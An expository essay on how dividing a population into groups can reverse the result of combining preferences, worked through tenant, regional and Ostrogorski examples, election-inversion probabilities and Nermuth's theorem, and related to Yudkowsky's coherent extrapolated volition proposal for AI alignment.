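# How dividing a population into groups changes the result of combining its wishes

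## What it means to combine wishes through groups

People who need a common decision can combine their wishes in a single count, or they can divide into groups, work out what each group wants, and combine the groups' answers. A referendum uses the first method, and a parliament with one seat per district uses the second. The two methods can give opposite answers from the same wishes, and redrawing the groups can change the grouped answer even if nobody changes their mind.

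Such cases belong to social choice theory, the study of how individual preferences turn into collective decisions. They also matter for AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values, because one well-known proposal would have a very powerful AI act on the combined wishes of all humanity. These are the wishes people would have if they learned more and thought longer, and the proposal does not fully explain how to combine them.

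### Extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) used an example with two boxes to distinguish what a person decides from what that person wants. Exactly one of the boxes, A or B, holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, guesses that it is in A, and asks for A. Someone who knows that it is in B and gives him A has done what he said without helping him, because Fred would have asked for B had he known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls taking box A Fred's decision and box B his volition.

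A person's extrapolated volition is what that person would want if better informed, clearer in thought and closer to the person they wish to be. The diamond example involves only better information. Clearer thought matters for someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but would find and prefer a simpler way after another week of thinking. Yudkowsky illustrates the wish to be a better person with Fred, who decides to murder Steve out of a hatred he disguises with excuses. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified at his plan if he hated less, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.

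Extrapolation becomes less reliable the further it goes, and the essay describes this with three measures that Yudkowsky calls ad hoc. Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when a person would not want a banana after getting one but would complain about not getting one. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as they are now. Yudkowsky warns humans to keep to short distances when they act for one another. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter, and no one should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition over Fred's protests. The warning applies at least as much to anyone who claims to know the volition of a whole group.

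### Coherence among many volitions

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Yudkowsky's proposal that an advanced AI act on what humanity's extrapolated volitions agree about. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an entry on the LessWrong forum, notes that people often also use "CEV" for a single person's idealised wishes. The distinction matters because wishes need combining only when there are several people.

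Yudkowsky uses "coherence" to mean strong agreement among many people's extrapolated volitions, when those volitions are clear and predictable on the matter in question and no strong disagreement opposes them. Coherence rises as more people agree and falls as more people disagree, though muddled opposition lowers it less. It also rises when people hold their wishes with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy. Unlike in a majority vote, a strong and unmuddled preference of 10% of humanity might therefore counter a minor, muddled preference of 60%, in Yudkowsky's example. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, argues that a small part of the population that strongly opposed hurting animals should be enough to prevent it, because most people would gain little from hurting them in a world with superintelligent AI.

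Coherence is also easier to block than to create. Preventing something takes less agreement than bringing about something specific, and the narrower the future the AI would steer humanity into, the more agreement it needs. Distance and spread weaken a "yes" faster than a "no". Yudkowsky gives the example of a distant future humanity that will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can follow. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop them from destroying existing cheesecakes.

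Under CEV, the AI should do nothing where people's volitions do not cohere. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone might want an AI not to turn them into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent the first and leave the toppings alone. This assumes that agreement exists somewhere. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which counts CEV among its precursors, does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to a coherent endpoint. *Position* (2026) objects at an earlier step, because CEV's test of correctness is still what humanity would want, and nobody can apply that test without first solving the whole problem of extrapolation. The paper would instead set minimum standards of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that even an extrapolated wish could not override. Combined wishes would then not decide some questions, and the rest would be left to pluralism.

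Yudkowsky calls CEV an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure for finding out what procedure humanity would want in its place. Shortly after setting out the rules about coherence, he withdraws them from that starting procedure and reclassifies them as provisional additions, because a rule requiring compromise is nearly impossible to remove if people must compromise on how to remove it. The programmers' first guess could then become permanent. This leaves a description of the considerations that should count, but no formula for weighing them.

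A note that Yudkowsky added to Arbital in 2023 shows how badly a candidate formula can fail. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested a "parliament" in which each participant bargains with a limited stock of influence, and a random participant becomes dictator if bargaining fails. Thomas Cederborg, a critic of CEV, pointed out that if 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, they can demand almost any concession in return for avoiding the lottery. Suppose the others value a good future at +1 and hell at −100. The lottery is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to each of them. The outcome depends almost entirely on the rule, even though every individual's wish enters the procedure on equal terms.

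People still disagreed about CEV in autumn 2026. Holly Elmore, who directs the campaign group PauseAI US, objected that Yudkowsky had not properly allowed for humanity's consent, and Liron Shapira replied in *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?* that CEV already had consent built in. Yudkowsky conceded in a 2023 note that CEV "probably wasn't a good move for baseline humans to try implementing", however long they deliberated.

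### The question of natural classes

Yudkowsky's definition of coherence goes directly from individual volitions to humanity, without mentioning groups. An unidentified LessWrong commenter asked whether there are "natural classes" of people whose extrapolated volitions are compatible with one another and incompatible with everybody else's. The comment appeared under *Why a Human (Or Group of Humans) Might Create UnFriendly AI*, a post that was online by 21 May 2012. The candidates were men and women, smart people and dumb people, and individualists and collectivists. At the extremes, all of humanity might be compatible, or each person might be incompatible with every other.

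The commenter then asked whether, if humanity as a whole did not cohere, we should go ahead with CEV at the cost of some individual volitions or favour one group over another. One person replied that of course people want to favour their own group, and another remark in the thread was that a programmer would rationally favour his own volition over CEV. Nobody discussed whether the classes exist.

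The question combines two conditions, that wishes are compatible within a class and that they are incompatible with wishes outside it. A class can meet one condition without the other. Women might agree with one another and also with men, in which case the division makes no difference. They might also disagree among themselves as much as they disagree with men, in which case women have no common will for a procedure to use. Whether real groups have a common will is an empirical question, and the commenter offered no evidence. The possible classes also overlap, since each man or woman is also more of an individualist or more of a collectivist. Answering the question for one pair of classes therefore does not settle which pair to use.

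*Justice After Identity* (2026), a paper on language models, argues that individual preferences do not automatically add up to a coherent collective will, and that a single moderate answer can hide several clusters of judgments based on incompatible values. This is a reason to look for groups before combining preferences, but it does not show what to do with the groups afterwards. A procedure that reduces each cluster to one answer can hide disagreement within the clusters in the same way.

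The order in which wishes are extrapolated and combined also matters. Stuart Armstrong's 2014 post *CEV* concludes that coherence becomes harder the further one extrapolates people's wishes. A commenter replied that it would be better to construct the coherent volition of humanity first and then extrapolate it. With groups, one must also choose whether to divide people before or after extrapolating their wishes. Yudkowsky's extrapolation includes people having "grown up farther together", so it must model how they would influence one another. Individualists who had grown up farther only with each other might want different things from individualists who had grown up farther with everyone. If so, dividing people into groups before extrapolation could change the wishes themselves before anyone combined them.

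### Nine people on three floors

An example with a small vote shows the effect of grouping exactly. Nine tenants live on three floors of a building, three to a floor, and must decide whether to allow dogs.

| | For dogs | Against | Margin | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First floor | 2 | 1 | +1 | for |
| Second floor | 2 | 1 | +1 | for |
| Third floor | 0 | 3 | −3 | against |
| Whole building | 4 | 5 | −1 | against |

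The three floors form a partition, a division of the population into groups in which each person belongs to exactly one group. A group's sub-volition is the combined will that a procedure ascribes to it. Here it is the floor's majority answer, so the first floor counts as wanting dogs although one of its three tenants does not.

The pooled majority is the option that wins when everyone is counted together. In the building, it is a ban on dogs, by five votes to four. The group-first majority is the option that wins when each group decides by majority and the groups' decisions are then combined by majority. Two of the three floors are for dogs, so the group-first majority is to allow them, although only four of the nine tenants want this. A case in which the two majorities differ is called a reversal.

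The same thing in symbols: let v be +1 for a tenant who wants dogs and −1 for one who does not. The pooled majority is the sign of the sum of all nine values,

sign(1 + 1 − 3) = sign(−1) = against,

where the three numbers are the floors' margins. The group-first majority takes the sign of each margin before adding:

sign(sign(1) + sign(1) + sign(−3)) = sign(1 + 1 − 1) = sign(1) = for.

The only difference is that we take the sign of each floor's total before adding the floors together. This turns the third floor's −3 into −1, so its unanimous opposition counts for no more than a bare majority would. Four tenants want dogs, which is the fewest that could win, because they need two votes on each of two floors.

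A reversal also needs the right partition. Nine people can form three groups of three in 280 different ways. With four people for dogs and five against, the minority wins two groups in 60 of these ways and only one group in the other 220. If the building voted by age group or by length of tenancy, the tenants who want dogs might well lose. Grouping by majority changes nothing in the commenter's two extreme cases, one class containing all of humanity and a separate class for every person. In the first, the group's majority is the pooled majority, and in the second, each group's decision is just one person's wish.

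### Why majority voting comes first

Yudkowsky says that coherence is more than a majority vote, so a result about votes does not automatically apply to CEV. Voting is still the place to start, because it is the simplest rule under which anyone can prove that grouping changes the result. The proof needs only nine people and no measure of muddle or of how strong a wish is. Nobody can run the same test on coherence until its considerations have agreed weights.

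Rules other than voting can also lose the information whose loss produces the reversal, because any rule that reduces a group to a verdict drops something about the people in it. Majority voting drops the size of the margin. A rule that takes account of the strength of wishes would drop that strength too, once it had settled what each group wants. Suppose eight of the nine tenants mildly want dogs, with a strength of 1 each, and the ninth, a third-floor tenant with a severe allergy, opposes them with a strength of 10. Counted together, the wishes come to 8 − 10 = −2, and the objection prevails, much as Yudkowsky's strong minority might. Counted by floors, the totals are +3, +3 and −8. If each floor passes on only its verdict, the result is two to one for dogs, and the allergy affects only the third floor's verdict. If each floor passes on its total, the sum is −2 again. Whether the grouping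 would change the result of a finished coherence rule therefore depends largely on what the rule passed on from each group.

The comparison with CEV is limited because a margin of five to four is far from the strong agreement that Yudkowsky requires. An AI following his rules would presumably leave the question of dogs alone, whichever side was ahead. A more worrying distortion for CEV may be that grouping can make agreement look stronger than it is. If two of the three tenants on every floor want dogs, the tenants are six to three in favour, but a count by floor is three to zero.

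## Comparing the grouped result with the pooled count on one question

Two ways of dividing the same people into groups can give different answers, even on a single yes-or-no question. In the following example, fifteen people live in five regions, and each region has one young, one middle-aged and one old resident.

| | Young | Middle-aged | Old | Yes–no | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region 1 | yes | yes | no | 2–1 | yes |
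| Region 2 | yes | no | yes | 2–1 | yes |
| Region 3 | no | yes | yes | 2–1 | yes |
| Region 4 | no | no | no | 0–3 | no |
| Region 5 | no | no | no | 0–3 | no |
| Yes–no | 2–3 | 2–3 | 2–3 | 6–9 | |
| Majority | no | no | no | | no |

Counted together, no wins by nine to six. By region, yes wins by three to two. By age band, no wins by three to zero. The regions therefore produce a reversal and the age bands do not, although nobody gives a different answer. (If the rows were five voters and the columns three separate questions, the same table would show the Ostrogorski paradox, the subject of the next section.)

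The difference comes from the people whom each group outvotes, because they count towards the side they opposed. Regions 1 to 3 each contain one person who answered no, and the regional count in effect moves these three people to yes. Nobody in regions 4 and 5 answered yes, so no one moves the other way:

6 yes answers + 3 outvoted no answers − 0 outvoted yes answers = 9.

By age band the sum is 6 + 0 − 6 = 0, because everyone who answered yes is in the minority in their band. Grouping by age gives the right winner, but it makes a proposal with 40% support look as if it had none.

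These sums are size-weighted, meaning that each group's decision counts in proportion to its membership. When the groups are all the same size, a size-weighted count always has the same winner as a count with one vote per group.

The grouped result depends on where the yes answers fall as well as how many there are. If the six had come from the young and middle-aged residents of regions 1 to 3, yes would still have won three regions. It would also have won two of the three age bands, by three to two each, so both partitions would have reversed the pooled majority.

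### How small a winning minority can be

Suppose there are m groups of k people, with m and k both odd so that nothing can tie. To win as cheaply as possible, an option needs a bare majority of the groups, (m + 1)/2, and a bare majority of the people in each, (k + 1)/2. It can do without any support elsewhere. The smallest winning minority is therefore

(m + 1)/2 × (k + 1)/2 = (m + 1)(k + 1)/4 people out of mk.

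Miller (2011), in *Election Inversions by the U.S. Electoral College*, derives the same formula for electoral districts. For the five regions it gives 6 × 4 / 4 = 6, so yes won with the fewest supporters possible. Swapping m and k does not change the formula, so six is also the minimum for three age bands of five.

As a share of the population, the minimum is ¼ × (1 + 1/m) × (1 + 1/k). This is always more than a quarter, and it approaches a quarter as the groups become larger and more numerous.

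| Groups | People in each | Smallest winning minority | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 of 9 | 44.4% |
| 5 | 3 | 6 of 15 | 40.0% |
| 11 | 11 | 36 of 121 | 29.8% |
| 101 | 101 | 2,601 of 10,201 | 25.5% |

In a large population, then, a little over 25% can defeat almost 75%. Miller traces this "25%–75% rule" to a remark by Schattschneider in 1942 and a more formal treatment by May in 1948.

Another layer of grouping lowers the minimum again. If 27 people form nine groups of three, and the nine groups form three blocks of three, an option can win with two supporters in each of two groups in each of two blocks, which is 8 of the 27 people (29.6%). With three layers of large groups, the limit is one eighth, and each further layer halves it. A procedure that found the will of households, then of towns, then of countries would have several such layers.

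Real votes rarely come close to the limit, but Miller describes how the American presidential election of 1860 would have if Abraham Lincoln had faced one opponent instead of three. Miller gives this opponent all the votes cast for the three, plus all of New Jersey's electoral votes. Lincoln still wins, because only 11 electoral votes change hands. He had carried most of the free states, generally by modest margins, while his opponents took most of the slave states almost unanimously. The fifteen-person table has the same pattern, with yes winning three regions narrowly and getting nothing in two.

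The case also shows that a count may reveal little about a group's wishes. Enslaved people could not vote, and Lincoln had no electors on the ballot in most of the states that later seceded. The unanimity of those states reflected who could vote and what choices they had.

### Groups of unequal size

When groups are weighted by size, an option needs the support of more than a quarter of the population to win, whatever the sizes of the groups. In a population of N people, the winning option must carry groups that together have more than N/2 members. More than half the members of each of those groups must support it, so it must have more than N/4 supporters.

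With one vote per group, there is no such floor. Suppose fifteen people form groups of 1, 1 and 13. If the two people on their own want yes and the other thirteen want no, yes wins by two groups to one with the support of 13% of the population. The same two people would still win if the third group had thirteen million members. Under size-weighting, the group of thirteen has 13 of the 15 votes, so a majority of seven within it decides the result.

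But a floor of a quarter is a weak guarantee, and weighting groups by size does not prevent reversals. The five regions are equal in size and still produce one. Miller recalculated American presidential elections as if each state's electoral votes had been exactly proportional to the votes cast there. Such weighting would have corrected the reversals of 1876 and 2000 but not the one in 1888, and it would have created a new one in 1916.

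Weighting groups by size can even introduce a reversal that one vote per group would have avoided. In *The Probability of Conflicts in a U.S. Presidential Type Election*, Feix, Lepelley and colleagues (2002) report an example from the joint council of 18 towns around Caen, France. In the local elections of 2001, left-wing parties won 54.3% of the votes and most of the towns, but only 26 of the council's 70 seats. Larger towns had more seats, though not in strict proportion to population, and Caen alone contributed 26 seats for the right. The published results show no votes for the right in eight of the towns, so the pooled count may understate its support there.

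### Dividing the groups further

One partition refines another if it only splits the existing groups and never moves people between them. It may seem that finer groups must bring the result closer to the pooled count, since the finest possible groups are single people. The fifteen-person example shows that this is wrong:

- One group containing everyone decides no, by nine to six.
- Five regions decide yes, by three to two.
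- Fifteen groups of one decide no, by nine to six.

Each partition refines the one before it. The first refinement reverses the result, and the second restores it. The grouped result always matches the pooled count when everyone is in one group or each person is in a separate group, so only the partitions in between can differ from it.

In a size-weighted count, splitting the regions into individuals one at a time turns the grouped result into the pooled one. With all five regions whole, yes leads 9–6. Splitting region 1 means its one outvoted resident now counts as a no, and the lead shrinks to 8–7. Splitting region 2 as well makes it 7–8, and no wins. Splitting region 3 gives the pooled count of 6–9. Splitting regions 4 and 5 changes nothing because they are unanimous.

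With one vote per group, splitting a unanimous region can change the result. If region 4 alone became three groups of one, its three no votes and region 5's one would beat yes by four to three. No one in region 4 had been outvoted before, so the result changes only because the region now has three votes instead of one. Under this rule a group gains power by presenting itself as several groups, and people who agree completely have the most to gain because they lose nothing by splitting up. A comparison between a coarse partition and a fine one therefore needs to weight the groups by size, or it will mix the effect of outvoted minorities with the effect of extra votes.

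### Two groups

If a population is divided into only two groups and each group's answer is weighted by its size, the larger group always decides the result, because there is no third group to form a majority with the smaller one. Suppose the larger group has 51 members and the smaller has 49. Twenty-six members of the larger group can then overrule the other 25 and all 49 people outside it. If two people moved from the larger group to the smaller, the group they joined would decide instead.

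If two groups have one vote each, they tie whenever they disagree. Their vote can't reverse the pooled result, because if both groups have a majority for yes, so does the whole population. But when they disagree, the result depends on the tie-breaking rule. If ties go to the pooled majority, the final result is always the pooled majority and the grouping has no effect. If a tie means that nothing changes, each group has a veto. Yudkowsky's rule that the AI should do nothing where volitions do not cohere would work much like this second rule, if each group counted as one volition.

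Men and women were the first pair of classes that the LessWrong commenter suggested. Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* gives 4.17 billion males and 4.13 billion females for 2026, or 50.26% and 49.74% of the world's population. Because men are the larger group, a size-weighted count by sex would follow the majority of men on every question. Just over half of men, about 2.09 billion people, could overrule the remaining 6.2 billion people. If 51% of men and 40% of women wanted something, the count by sex would come out in favour, although only 45.5% of humanity wanted it.

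A majority this small is a poor basis for giving one sex all the power, and it does not last. Women outnumbered men until 1971 and will probably do so again from 2088, according to Statistics Times (2025), which takes its figures from *World Population Prospects 2024*. The United Nations still listed that edition as its flagship population report in September 2026. Even if nobody's wishes had changed, the same procedure would have adopted women's wishes in 1970 and men's in 2026.

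The minimum age also matters. *World*, a page of population statistics for 2026, puts the number of people under fifteen at 1,999 million. If there are about 105 boys for every 100 girls at that age, boys outnumber girls by about 49 million, which is more than the male surplus in the whole population. Among people aged fifteen and over, women would then outnumber men by about 6 million. That is roughly 0.1% of that age group, so small errors in the estimates could reverse it. Still, excluding children, even for unrelated reasons, might transfer every decision from men to women.

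A third category would change the balance again. If it held slightly more than 42.35 million people, drawn equally from men and women, neither men nor women would make up half of humanity. Any two of the three groups could then outvote the remaining one, so a group with half a percent of the population would have as much power as each of the others.

### The chance of a reversal

How often the grouped result reverses the pooled majority depends on how opinions arise. The simplest assumption is that everyone answers by tossing a fair coin, independently of everyone else, a model social choice theorists call impartial culture. The fifteen people can then answer in 2¹⁵ = 32,768 equally likely ways. Counting by region reverses the pooled majority in 4,320 of them (13.2%), and counting by age band does so in 4,200 (12.8%). These figures keep the two partitions fixed and vary the answers. A different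 calculation, which varies the partition for a fixed set of answers, matters when someone has to justify a grouping.

For many large groups of equal size, the chance is

arccos(√(2/π))/π ≈ 0.206, or about 20.6%.

The formula follows from the correlation between a group's margin and its verdict. Let X be a group's margin (yes answers minus no answers) divided by its standard deviation. In a large group, X is close to a standard normal variable. The correlation between X and its sign is the average absolute value of X, which is √(2/π) ≈ 0.798 for a standard normal variable. The pooled majority depends on the sign of the sum of the X's, and the group-first majority depends on the sign of the sum of their signs. These two sums have the same correlation as X and its sign because the groups are independent and alike.

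When there are many groups, the two sums are jointly normal. Two such variables with correlation ρ have opposite signs with probability arccos(ρ)/π. Geometrically, the two sums correspond to two directions in a plane, separated by an angle whose cosine is ρ, here 37.1 degrees. A random point in the plane gives the sums opposite signs if it falls in either of two wedges of that angle, which together cover 2 × 37.1/360, or 20.6%, of the plane.

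Feix and colleagues (*Economic Theory*, 2004) reached nearly the same number by another method. They calculated exact values for small numbers of groups with very many voters each, and simulated larger numbers of groups with a million random draws per case. The exact values were 16.2% for three groups and 18.1% for five, and the simulations levelled off at around 20.5%. They found only 4.2% for four groups, mostly because two–two ties, which occur 37.5% of the time, do not count as reversals.

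*The Theoretical Shapley-Shubik Probability of an Election Inversion* (De Mouzon, Laurent and colleagues, 2018) credits the formula for the limit of 20.595% to Hinich, Mickelsen and Ordeshook, who published it in 1975. *Asymptotic probability of majority inversion under a general binomial voting model* (Kaniovski and Zaigraev, 2021) reports that Kikuchi derived an equivalent expression in 2016.

Feix and colleagues used a second model, in which each group has its own level of support, drawn at random between 0% and 100%. This allows for groups whose members tend to agree. Reversals are a little rarer than in the first model, at 12.5% for three groups and 14.3% for five. May proved in 1948 that the rate approaches one sixth as the number of groups grows.

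In 2007 Wilson and Pritchard published results that cast doubt on the figures from this second model, in a paper also available as *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012). Their table lists 15.9% for five groups and 27.0% for nine. Lepelley, Merlin and Rouet replied with an explanation of the disagreement and further methods of calculation in *Three ways to compute accurately the probability of the referendum paradox* (2011).

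Five groups split three to two in 20 of the 32 possible patterns of verdicts, and the two outweigh the three with probability 27/120. They split four to one in 10 patterns, and the one outweighs the four with probability 1/120. The overall probability that the minority of groups outweighs the majority is therefore (20 × 27 + 10 × 1)/(32 × 120), or 14.3%, which supports Feix and colleagues. The same method gives 15.4% for nine groups, in line with May's limit. The dispute does not affect the figure of 20.6% for fair coins.

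### Why real opinions are not coin flips

The 20.6% chance of a reversal does not apply to ordinary decisions, because it assumes that people answer like fair coins, which almost always produce a near-tie. Among a million people, the standard deviation of the number of yes answers is only 500. If the count is 501,000 to 499,000, two standard deviations from an even split, the chance that many equal groups reverse it is about 0.4%. The 20.6% is higher because it is an average over results that are mostly even closer than that.

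The coin model also cannot represent a real lead. If every coin were even slightly biased towards yes, every group would decide yes once the groups were large enough. Feix and colleagues therefore tried a model in which support varies from group to group around an overall average. With 51 groups, average support of 52% and group support spread evenly between 42% and 62%, about 7% of votes end in a reversal. Raising the average to 53%, with the same spread, reduces this to around 1.5%.

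People in different groups may also respond to the same events and arguments. De Mouzon and colleagues studied the case in which a single level of support, drawn at random, applies to everyone in three equal groups. They estimated numerically that the chance of a reversal is about 0.13/√n, where n is the number of voters per group. For groups of 10,000, that is about 0.13%. In large populations, the groups can disagree only if the common level of support is extremely close to a half, which is rare.

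Reversals in historical elections also depend on a close result. Miller counts three reversals in the 46 American presidential elections from 1828 to 2008, all among the twelve in which the popular-vote winner led by about three percentage points or less. He also shifted each election's results up and down uniformly across the states to see when the winner would change. From this he estimates that the chance of a reversal is about a quarter when the more popular candidate has 50.5% of the vote, an eighth at 51%, and almost zero above 52%. He makes an exception for extreme sectional conflict like that of 1860.

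The exception may matter more than the rule for anyone who groups people by what they want. The "natural classes" in the LessWrong comment are classes of people who think alike, which American states are not supposed to be. Such classes could have stable and very different leanings. Kaniovski and Zaigraev, who call the fair-coin model "extremely rigid", analyse a model in which each group has its own fixed probability of a yes. In their introductory example, three groups of 100 voters have 60, 70 and 10 in favour, so yes wins two of the three groups with only 140 of the 300 votes. If each group had millions of people with the leanings in this example, independent variation between individuals would practically never change a group's verdict or the pooled majority, so the chance of a reversal would be close to 100%. It would stay there on every question that divided the groups in the same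 way.

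## Combining several questions: the Ostrogorski paradox

The fifteen answers in the regional example could also come from five voters who each answer three questions: whether to build a bridge, open a library and ban cars from the town centre. With Y for yes and N for no, the voters' answers are YYN, YNY, NYY, NNN and NNN. Two parties stand for election, one promising all three measures (YYY) and the other promising none (NNN). Each voter backs the party that shares more of their answers.

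| Voter | Answers | Shared with all-yes party | Shared with all-no party | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | YYN | 2 | 1 | all-yes |
| 2 | YNY | 2 | 1 | all-yes |
| 3 | NYY | 2 | 1 | all-yes |
| 4 | NNN | 0 | 3 | all-no |
| 5 | NNN | 0 | 3 | all-no |
| Total | | 6 | 9 | 3–2 for all-yes |

The all-yes party wins by three to two. But the bridge, the library and the car ban each have only two supporters, so a majority rejects each of the winner's promises. This is the Ostrogorski paradox. The issue-wise majority is the package made up of the majority answer to each question. Here it is NNN, the losing party's programme.

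This is also an effect of partition, but the groups consist of answers instead of people. The election groups the answers by person, into five groups of three, while separate votes on the measures group them by question, into three groups of five. Voters 1 to 3 each answered no once, and those three answers are left out when the voters choose a party, just as the outvoted residents were left out of the regional count.

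The pooled count of nine to six is less decisive here than it was for the regions, where all fifteen answers concerned one proposal. Adding views on the bridge to views on the library gives the number of answers that a programme satisfies, regardless of who gave them. The choice between the two programmes depends on whether the aim is to satisfy more answers, which favours the all-no programme, or to give more people most of what they asked for, which favours the all-yes programme.

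### Ostrogorski's complaint and the modern paradox

Moisei Ostrogorski criticised permanent political parties in *Democracy and the Organization of Political Parties* (1902). *Two-stage discrete aggregation* (Nermuth, 1992) quotes a passage from the 1912 French edition that explains part of his complaint. Ostrogorski thought elections were mostly votes of confidence in the governing party, because party programmes mixed all the major questions together. Some voters chose a party for one measure and some for another, so nobody could tell whether any particular measure had a majority.

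Douglas Rae and Hans Daudt published the paradox in 1976 and named it after Ostrogorski. *The Ostrogorski Paradox* (Kelly, 1989) reports that nobody had announced the result before 1976, when the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe also presented a related version. *Voting paradoxes and referenda* (Nurmi, 1998) reproduces Rae and Daudt's example, which has three groups with 20% of the electorate each and a fourth with 40%. The groups' answers follow the same pattern as those of the five voters, so 60% vote for one party, but on each issue 60% prefer the other party's position.

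Ostrogorski objected in that passage that an election does not reveal which measures have majority support. The paradox goes further. In Rae and Daudt's example, 60% of the voters support the winner even though none of the winner's measures has majority support.

### The strict and weaker versions

A majority rejects the winner's position on every question in the strict version of the paradox, and on most questions in the weaker version. Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, gives an example of the weaker version with only three voters, whose answers are YNN, NNY and YNY. The all-no party beats the all-yes party by two to one, although a majority wants yes on the first and third questions.

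Bezembinder and van Acker generalised the paradox in *The ostrogorski paradox and its relation to nontransitive choice* (1985). As Grandi describes their approach, they defined two rules for choosing between a pair of parties:

- The representative outcome is the party that a majority of individuals support.
- The direct outcome is the party that wins a majority of the questions, when each question goes to the party whose position a majority of individuals share.

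The paradox occurs whenever the direct and representative outcomes differ. Both are group-first majorities, and either can disagree with the pooled count. In the strict version, the representative outcome always disagrees with it, because if "no" wins every question, it must also win the total. In the three-voter example, the pooled count is five to four for "no", which matches the election result but not the direct outcome. Grouping by question is therefore not inherently more faithful to people's answers than grouping by person.

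Deb and Kelsey published necessary and sufficient conditions for constructing a generalised Ostrogorski paradox in 1987. For the strict version with odd numbers of voters and questions, a short count gives the condition. Let n be the number of voters and m the number of questions. For the all-yes party to win, at least (n + 1)/2 voters must each give at least (m + 1)/2 yes answers, which makes (n + 1)(m + 1)/4 in all. For no to win every question, each question can have at most (n − 1)/2 yes answers, which makes m(n − 1)/2 in all. Both can happen only if

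(n + 1)(m + 1)/4 ≤ m(n − 1)/2, which simplifies to (n − 3)(m − 1) ≥ 4.

The condition is also sufficient, because the winning party's supporters can spread their yes answers evenly over the questions. With three voters the left-hand side is zero, so the strict version is impossible however many questions there are. Five voters and three questions give exactly 2 × 2 = 4, so the opening example is the smallest possible case. The strict version is also possible for all larger odd numbers of voters and questions.

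With more voters and questions, the winning party's positions can be much less popular. If there are 101 of each, the all-yes party can win with at most 26 voters sharing its position on any question. It needs 51 voters to answer yes to 51 questions each, and these 2,601 answers can be spread so that every question receives 25 or 26 of them.

### Nermuth's theorem

Nermuth proved that almost no rule for combining answers makes the grouping irrelevant, so the problem is not specific to majority rule. The proof covers any finite set of answers and any way of dividing it into groups. The groups need not be equal in size or form the rows and columns of a table. This extends Deb and Kelsey's results, which concerned majority voting on such tables.

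For yes-or-no answers, the theorem applies to every rule that meets three conditions:

- If all the answers are the same, the rule returns that answer.
- The result depends on how many answers are yes, and not on who gave them.
- Changing an answer from no to yes never changes the result from yes to no.

Together these conditions mean that yes wins whenever it reaches some fixed quota, such as a half, two thirds or unanimity. Each group may have its own quota, and the final step may have another. Nermuth showed that the overall result still depends on who is in which group unless one of the two answers wins every time it occurs at all. Either a single no anywhere blocks a yes, or a single yes anywhere is enough to pass it. (The theorem leaves aside the trivial partitions, with everyone in one group or each person alone.)

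A two-thirds requirement therefore does not solve the problem. The nine tenants from the first example could require two thirds of the votes on each floor and then two thirds of the floors. The four who want dogs would still win with two votes on each of two floors, even though two thirds of all the tenants is six.

A second theorem concerns two partitions of the same answers. They always give the same result only if they use the same rule for any group that appears in both, and if every other step is a veto rule in favour of the same answer. Majority votes by person and by question cannot meet this condition, so they give different results for some set of answers.

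The theorems also cover ordered scales such as exam grades. In Nermuth's example, two students each take four exams in each of five subjects, graded from 1 (best) to 5. The university averages the exams in each subject and rounds to a whole grade, with halves rounded in the student's favour, then averages and rounds the five subject grades. The female student's exam grades average 1.45, better than the male student's 1.9, but she receives an overall grade of 2 and he receives a 1. Rounding improved his grade by half a point in every subject, but worsened three of her subject averages from 1.75 to 2.

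Nermuth adds that averaging without rounding avoids the problem, just as passing on each floor's total preserved the allergic tenant's objection.

The third condition is essential. Nermuth describes a rule that meets only the first two. Every group has an odd number of members, and yes wins if the number of yes answers is odd. Every such grouping gives the same result, because the number of groups in which yes wins is odd exactly when the total number of yes answers is odd. But one more person answering yes can change the result from yes to no, so the rule is useless for finding out what people want.

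### A cycle of four votes

The five voters also have no stable preference among the possible packages. Suppose the all-yes programme is in force and they may vote on changes to it.

| Winner | Loser | Voters for the winner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YYN | YYY | 1, 4, 5 | 3–2 |
| YNN | YYN | 2, 4, 5 | 3–2 |
| NNN | YNN | 3, 4, 5 | 3–2 |
| YYY | NNN | 1, 2, 3 | 3–2 |

They repeal the car ban, then the library and then the bridge. Each repeal passes because the two packages in the vote differ on only one question, and each question has a majority against it. Once all three measures are gone, a majority prefers having all of them back to having none. The majority preferences form a cycle, as in the voting paradox Condorcet described in 1785.

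A Condorcet winner is a package that does not lose a direct vote against any other. Kelly proved that with three questions, whenever a strict Ostrogorski paradox occurs, none of the eight possible packages is a Condorcet winner. Even a new party with a mixed programme would therefore lose to some other programme. Kelly conjectured that the same holds for larger odd numbers of questions.

The conjecture follows from a result in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025). If most voters reject one answer in a package, changing that answer produces a package that beats the original, so only the issue-wise majority can be a Condorcet winner. In the strict paradox the issue-wise majority also loses, so there is no Condorcet winner. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) accordingly treats the paradox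 as a form of Condorcet's paradox, using a wider definition under which the issue-wise majority may lose to any other package, not just its opposite.

The weaker version does not have to produce a cycle. In the example with three voters, taking the majority on each issue gives YNY, which neither party offers. This package beats each of the other seven. A third party with that programme would defeat both existing parties, so the paradox here results from a poor choice of programmes.

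Kelly also states that a strict paradox on three questions always produces a cycle through six packages. The opening example seems to be an exception, because packages with the same number of yes answers tie and the longest cycle without a tie has four packages.

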